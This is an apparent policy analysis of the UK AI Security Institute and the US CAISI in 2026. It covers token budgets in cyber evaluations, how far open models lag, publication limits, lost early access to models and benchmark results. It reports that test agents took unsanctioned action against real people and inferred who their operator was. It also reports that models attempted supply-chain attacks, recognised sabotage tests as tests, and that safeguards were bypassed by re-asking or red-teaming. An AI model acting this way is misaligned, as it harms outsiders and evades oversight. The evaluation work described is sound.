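A model working as an agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing, so testers usually set a limit in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, each somewhat shorter than an English word on average. AISI had long allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that larger token budgets led to higher success rates. By July, AISI had extended the finding to other fields and concluded that a fixed budget can systematically understate what the newest models can do.

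AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes an experiment in which the team tested each model at increasing token budgets, rather than just once, and recorded how the score changed. About 8 percent of the hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. On two public software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, is the technical version, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

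More computing did not help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving well within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, extra attempts help an agent when it can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, but help little when it has no way to tell whether it was right.

A small budget matters most for the longest tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, following a power law:

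tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first and doesn't affect short ones. Governments worry most about the long tasks because serious attacks take a long time.

Suppose a model can carry out an attack that would take a specialist ten hours, and two testers examine it. One allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the other allows 50 million. AISI's estimates of the time horizon at the frontier in July 2026 were roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger. The ten-hour attack is far beyond the 2-hour horizon, so most of the first tester's runs will stop early and count as failures. It is within the 14-hour horizon, so the second tester will see it succeed more than four times in five. The two testers would give a minister opposite answers about whether the model can do a day's work for a hacker.

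AISI's published prices give an idea of what the better answer costs. A range run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, or $0.85 per million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of the 96 narrow tasks, each using its whole token budget, would cost the following:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
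| Cost of one attempt | $2.13 | $42.50 |
| Cost of 480 attempts | $1,020 | $20,400 |

These figures are rough because prices differ between models and an attempt that succeeds stops early. With twenty times as much computing, the horizon was seven times as long. If tokens had been the only limit, the power law would imply a horizon at least 20 times as long, so the model's ability must have limited it too. The two measures don't match exactly, because AISI fitted the power law to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success in 80 percent of attempts.

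For an institute with £66 million a year, $20,400 is a trivial sum, and limiting tests to 2.5 million tokens to save money would not be worthwhile. But longer tasks cost more to test. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens. At the same price per token, 480 attempts of only one billion tokens each would cost $408,000 per model, and the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. A company can spread such costs over its customers. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

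Time may be an even tighter limit. AISI tested the unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. A median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so 12 runs fit into four days only if several run in parallel. With the slower GPT-6 Astra, one median run takes nearly two days. If a task takes a model longer than the developer gives testers access, they can't finish it before the release, whatever their budget.

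The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before the July study, the growth trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower budget, it doubles about every three months at the higher one. A government that planned its defences around the lower-budget tests would overestimate how much time it has.

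AISI now tests frontier models at several computing budgets and reports how the score changes between them. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and has published a tool, optstop, that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough and allocates computing to where the uncertainty is greatest.

Long runs with capable agents also carry the risk that the agents will act outside the test. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took what it called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had received a warning in April, when an agent inside one of its isolated test environments identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. In October, AISI described changes to the security of its testing environment and admitted that work remained. Later that month, it published an analysis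 of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target through software or suppliers it relies on. AISI deserves some credit for publishing all this, but it needs to be able to contain models reliably if it is going to tell companies how to do so.

### Reports, software and warnings to developers

In its founding document for AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government tasked the institute with building up evidence so that ministers could make better policy. Most of what AISI publishes is evidence of this kind, and it leaves policymaking to others.

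AISI's broadest publication is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025. It covers two years of tests in hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and AI's influence on people's opinions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the government will use the report in policy and in dealings with developers, and that the report should "cut through hype and misinformation". A company's system card describes one model at one moment, usually with tests the company chose. AISI has given the same tests to successive models from rival companies, so it can show a trend that no single developer is well placed to report. Its record is perhaps AI's closest equivalent to the Hurricane Center's long record of forecast errors, though outsiders can't recalculate AISI's results from public data.

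AISI also releases much of its software for free. Inspect, released in April 2024, runs tests and can have another model grade the answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a kit for isolating agents from other computers, and tools for searching the records of long runs. In June 2026 it released parts of the research system behind its own tests. A university or a smaller country's institute can therefore start testing without building all of these tools, and can repeat a public test with the same code. Much of this work would stay useful even if the laboratories stopped sharing their models.

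Most of what AISI gives developers, such as its reports of weaknesses in their safeguards, is private. In spring 2026 its red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weak points, got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of work. The Star reports that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It has also begun attacking the monitors that laboratories use internally to watch their own AI agents. Outsiders would otherwise have to trust that these monitors work.

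### The lag of open-weight models

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of closed models and models that anyone can download, to find out how long the hacking ability of the best closed models takes to appear in downloadable ones. AISI didn't need any company's permission to do this. Developers can monitor a closed model, block users or withdraw it, but they can't do any of this once the parameters are public, so the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

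To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI gave both the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance, and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 of its narrow tasks so that it could include older results, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

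The small budget looks odd given AISI's other July finding, but each open model still matched the same closed one when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks. The seven-month figure is weaker because it is based on only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag may lengthen again, because all the closed models in these matches came out before Mythos and GPT-5.5, which AISI considered two of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI said the result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. A joint assessment with CAISI, also in July, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

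The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again. A range run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse on the ranges, but an attacker could afford about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### What AISI can publish

AISI decides what to test and writes most of the tests, but it has less control over what reaches the public. Some of its findings appear only in developers' documents. By late October 2026, AISI's publications list had no separate report of the GPT-6 Astra monitoring tests described in OpenAI's system card, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what AISI found.

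The terms of the companies' access agreements with AISI are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay a report, ask for changes or stop it. The published record shows at least that the companies have no general power to suppress bad news. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and it named the model in the headline. AISI has also broken several companies' safeguards and published the methods.

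AISI's publications can't show what it left out. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to get weapon instructions out of a chatbot would help people who want to do harm. But it could also hide a finding that was merely embarrassing to a company AISI depends on for access. AISI could publish the terms of its agreements with companies without revealing anything dangerous, and this would largely settle whether such findings can be withheld.

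Accounts of what AISI learns from the companies also differ. AISI says its partnerships give it "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star says its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both may be true if the companies share general methods but not the details. AISI has no legal power to demand more, and a company can withhold a model altogether, as Anthropic reportedly did for a time in 2026.

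### How it answers to Parliament

AISI is a directorate of a government department, so ministers speak for it in Parliament. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle, then science secretary, promised to keep both Houses informed of its work. Later that year, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

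Ministers have used the institute's early access to models to promote it. In June 2026 one told the Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bad news came out through the press. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned the prime minister that September about Anthropic's withholding of a model, which the Financial Times had already reported.

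Parliament's committees can also question AISI directly, but in 2026 one of them had trouble arranging a meeting. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied in the minister for AI.

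AISI published an evaluation of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, but took most of the summer to offer MPs a date. The delay may have been due only to poor scheduling, and the committee was asking about jobs, which are a small part of AISI's work. But AISI keeps its agreements and much of its research private, so questions from a committee are one of the few ways anyone outside government can find out how it uses its access.

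## The 17 days in 2026 when the UK lost early access to new models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. Politico revealed the request on 24 September, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the loss of access at 17 days, but that is only the time between the two news reports. Neither government seems to have published the date of the request, and Anthropic had already withheld one model from AISI for more than three weeks when Politico's story appeared.

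### Earlier American restrictions

Over the summer Washington had tightened its control over who could use American models. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States and took effect at once. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everybody. The government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

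Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). The US system for reviewing models before release is voluntary on paper, but after June both companies knew that the government could turn a request into an order overnight.

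### Which models AISI missed

On 1 September Anthropic launched a new model in two versions, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 went only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, with safeguards designed to let them do that work. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

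AISI was not among the recipients. The Financial Times broke the story, and Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week, on 3 September, after AISI had tested it.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, President Trump met Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July, at the United Nations in New York. Politico published its story on 24 September. On 25 September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

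There is little evidence for a second refusal. The claim appears to combine the launch of Opus 5.5 with Politico's report of what the White House had asked for. Kelly asked both companies to confirm the story and had no reply by publication. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic may well have withheld Opus 5.5 too, but there is no public account of a separate decision to do so.

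| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No | AISI's director acknowledged it |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes | OpenAI's system card |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Probably not | Unnamed officials' account of the request |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Probably not | Unnamed officials' account of the request |
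| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Yes, over four days | AISI's own report |

### What officials said on the record

Nearly everything known about the request comes from anonymous sources. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a senior US administration official and another person familiar with the matter told Politico that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic turned down Politico's request for comment and OpenAI turned down Bloomberg's, while neither outlet got an answer from the White House.

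Sources in both governments gave the same account, so the request almost certainly happened, but its timing and force are less certain. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September. Either the White House made its request earlier than Butcher suggests, or Anthropic held the model back before being asked, perhaps because of what had happened in June.

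The strongest evidence is that Anthropic said only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, and Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, acknowledged that the institute did not have it.

### The American reasons

The senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before the companies shared new models with partners. The official also said that the White House had asked "because they're American companies", and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

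The security argument is reasonable for a model like Mythos 5.1. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and it makes sense to repair those flaws before more people can use it. But AISI is a small group of testers in an allied government, and it had been handling unreleased models for more than two years. Its tests also help make models safer, since developers have repaired safeguards that AISI broke. The argument is weaker still for models that went on general sale, because after launch paying customers could use the same models the White House had wanted to keep from AISI.

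The official's claim about established policy is hard to reconcile with the record. AISI published its results on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in time for OpenAI's system card. The official could still be right if US agencies had finished reviewing each model before AISI began, but nobody has shown that they did.

### The British response and the return of access

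The British government's public response was mild. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". At the United Nations, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Meanwhile, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, and The Telegraph credited his lobbying with changing the White House's mind.

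The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, called the reversal a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Telegraph also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

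On 12 October, Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The statement did not name the models or describe any new terms. The clearest evidence that early access had returned is that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before OpenAI released it.

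Neither government has said whether US agencies still go first. The order matters because the original request was to wait, and a long enough wait would have much the same effect as a ban. If an American review takes up most of the period before a launch, AISI could formally have access but only a few days to use it. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but this does not show that the terms had become worse, because it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, before the interruption.

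### Why AISI could not insist

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the laboratories' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The events of September showed that the company's home government must also be willing. The UK lost early access even though Anthropic had given AISI its models for years and, judging by its announcement, still wanted to share Mythos 5.1 with foreign partners.

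Parliament could deal with an unwilling company by passing a law that, for example, required developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. Such a law would do much less against the US government. If Washington used export controls to forbid a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company could most simply obey both governments by keeping the model out of Britain. AISI would still not have the model, and British businesses would lose it too. The law would at least give the company a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf, to protect its British sales.

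### What AISI could still test

The request concerned unreleased models, so most of AISI's other work could continue. The institute could still study public models, including open-weight ones, and keep building tests for later models.

AISI could learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1, which was the same model with stricter safeguards and was on general sale. But the safeguards make hacking tests harder to interpret, because a refusal can look like a lack of skill. AISI's red team could try to get past them, but this takes time and might not reveal everything the model can do.

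Buying a model after its release is also too late for some purposes. AISI could not report a fault to Anthropic in time for a fix before launch, or warn British hospitals and utilities about a new hacking ability before the public had access to it.

The gap of a few weeks probably did little practical harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were more worried about the future, since AISI can "no longer take privileged access for granted" and faces competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They suggested that it do more work that does not need unreleased models, such as helping to set requirements for the British firms that will test AI in critical infrastructure. That would make AISI more resilient, but it would not replace early testing, because a firm that checks a hospital's software learns little about unreleased models.

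### The letters of 29 and 30 November

Seven weeks after access returned, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about a much larger problem than the lost access. Their four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), is dated 29 November. The government published it on 30 November, and Burnham quoted from it the same day while giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times reported the main points in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

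The directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They thought this had made the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, potentially causing serious harm. They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

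AISI's work supports the warning about safety techniques. Its testers have broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried, and some models could recognise its sabotage tests as tests. AISI depends more on the companies for evidence about self-improvement. It can measure how well a model does research tasks, but only the companies know in detail how much of their work they have handed over to AI. This part of the warning therefore probably relies more on what the companies tell AISI than its hacking results do. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist of AISI, had gone further in October, telling The Guardian that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months.

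The passages of the letter that Burnham read out or Reuters quoted do not mention access to models or ask for legal powers. But Burnham, the person best placed to act on the letter, treated it as a reason to act. He told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

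Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency, but accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His principles included human control, transparency, independent verification of how companies develop AI, and making the most of its benefits. He added that it was not "all doom". That evening his office published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), a two-page letter to the committee of senior MPs that regularly questions the prime minister.

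### Plans for legislation

Ministers do not appear to have announced a bill that would let AISI require access to a model. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October, but the accompanying measures were narrower. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Telegraph had expected firmer amendments that would tighten critical infrastructure companies' duties to report AI-related breaches. Those duties would apply to companies such as power and water suppliers, and would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to show AISI anything before a launch.

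A much stronger proposal came from outside the government. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sponsored a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict work that could lead to it. In September, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban, and that the government had answered that it was not the right approach. A British ban would not have helped AISI test models that companies develop in California.

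Burnham's principle of independent verification is the closest the government has come to arguing for legal access, because nobody can verify how a company develops its models without seeing inside it. But he proposed it as part of an international agreement, which would need the support of the US government.

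## The US testing center and its limited say in federal decisions

The United States already had a civilian body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. CAISI has expert staff and publishes careful evaluations, lately of Chinese models. But its results seem to have had little effect on the government's decisions that summer to block two American models and delay a third.

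### Two new names and three directors

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, first renamed the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute in 2025. After the change, observers expected the institute to shift from making AI safe to speeding up its development. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute kept testing models.

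Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order by Trump that the executive branch use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order led to CAISI's second new name, and by mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Changes of leadership probably damaged the center more than changes of name did. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

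Chris Fall took over the center in late April and resigned about three months later. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that an official called his appointment "always intended to be temporary" and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In the meantime, Arvind Raman, who had run NIST only since the end of June, became acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November.

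### Money, staff and agreements

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer reports that CAISI is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The loan brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026, and AISI has almost six times as much. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its funding unless Congress makes up the difference.

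CAISI's budget would pay for few long tests. If hacking tests with a billion tokens per attempt cost about $408,000 per model, testing 16 models would cost about $6.5 million, more than two-fifths of the budget.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Still, Transformer writes that CAISI's experts are widely considered among the strongest technical staff in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend.

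CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to see unreleased American models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's partnerships with the American and British governments.

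Later in May the Commerce Department deleted its web page about the three new agreements and gave no reason. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since The Next Web still listed Google DeepMind as a partner when Fall resigned.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, to help evaluate models that the government may buy. This could become one of CAISI's better ways to influence federal decisions, because a purchasing office has to decide whether to buy a model and can use test results to do so.

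### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. CAISI (2026) concluded that its performance was closer to GPT-5's, then eight months old.

Because DeepSeek had released the model's parameters, CAISI could run its own copy on cloud servers, much as NIST runs face recognition software. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and repeated one of the developer's tests, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. It got the same result, which made a setup mistake a less likely cause of any poor scores on other tests.

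The main evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
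| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro does better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and is nearly level with it on science questions. It falls well behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not released it, so no developer could have trained a model on its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, mostly private.

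This pattern explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek, whose own report had left out the three CAISI tests that were hardest for V4 Pro. A developer can choose benchmarks after seeing its model's results, but CAISI committed to its set in advance.

To turn nine results into one, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

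*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. These gaps mean that if V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is within the margins of error.

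CAISI calculated the eight-month lag by finding the older American model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends on how much weight each of the five fields gets. CAISI weighted them equally, so one abstract reasoning test counted for as much as three mathematics tests. A user would find almost no lag in mathematics but a large one in hacking.

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the 285 puzzles. It also limited each attempt at the hacking and PortBench tasks to a million tokens, counting some kinds of token more heavily. Low token limits reduce the newest models' scores the most, so GPT-5.5's true lead may be larger than the table shows. However, raising the limit did not change AISI's own comparison of open and closed models.

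The evaluation favoured DeepSeek on cost. The only American model of similar ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI had found the company's models behind American ones on cost, performance and security. NIST has said that CAISI will advocate for American interests abroad, so it is reassuring that CAISI was willing to report that a Chinese model had become good value.

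### Later tests of Chinese models

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its own hacking tasks. The two institutes share some software but used largely different tests, so their agreement is good evidence that the four-month lag in hacking ability is about right.

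GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but they seemed harder to get around than those of other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can bypass the safeguards.

The two institutes then tested another Chinese model together. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so defenders could read it before anyone could download the model. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how the model was hosted at the time.

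One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

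The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The one success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but one in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent.

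The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the comparison measures the models' ability. The version of an American model that the public can buy has its safeguards on and might well be less useful to an attacker than Kimi K3.

CAISI next assessed GLM-5.3, in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, and in their own simulated tests simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that a public body had separately confirmed the model's capabilities.

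### The June 2026 order and the NSA

In 2026, the government set up another system for American models that gives CAISI no defined role. On 21 May, Trump rejected an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says this was reportedly because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, which gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from a reported 90 in the earlier draft.

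The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (EO 14409), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a system that works roughly as follows.

1. The agencies design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide how high a score makes it a "covered frontier model".
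2. A developer can volunteer a model it is still building, to find out whether it qualifies.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting several officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

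Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release, as news reports often describe it. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 31 March and sell it to the public on 30 April. The government could start testing on 1 March, two months before the public could use the model. It would have far more time than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer three days, or none, without breaking any rule. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

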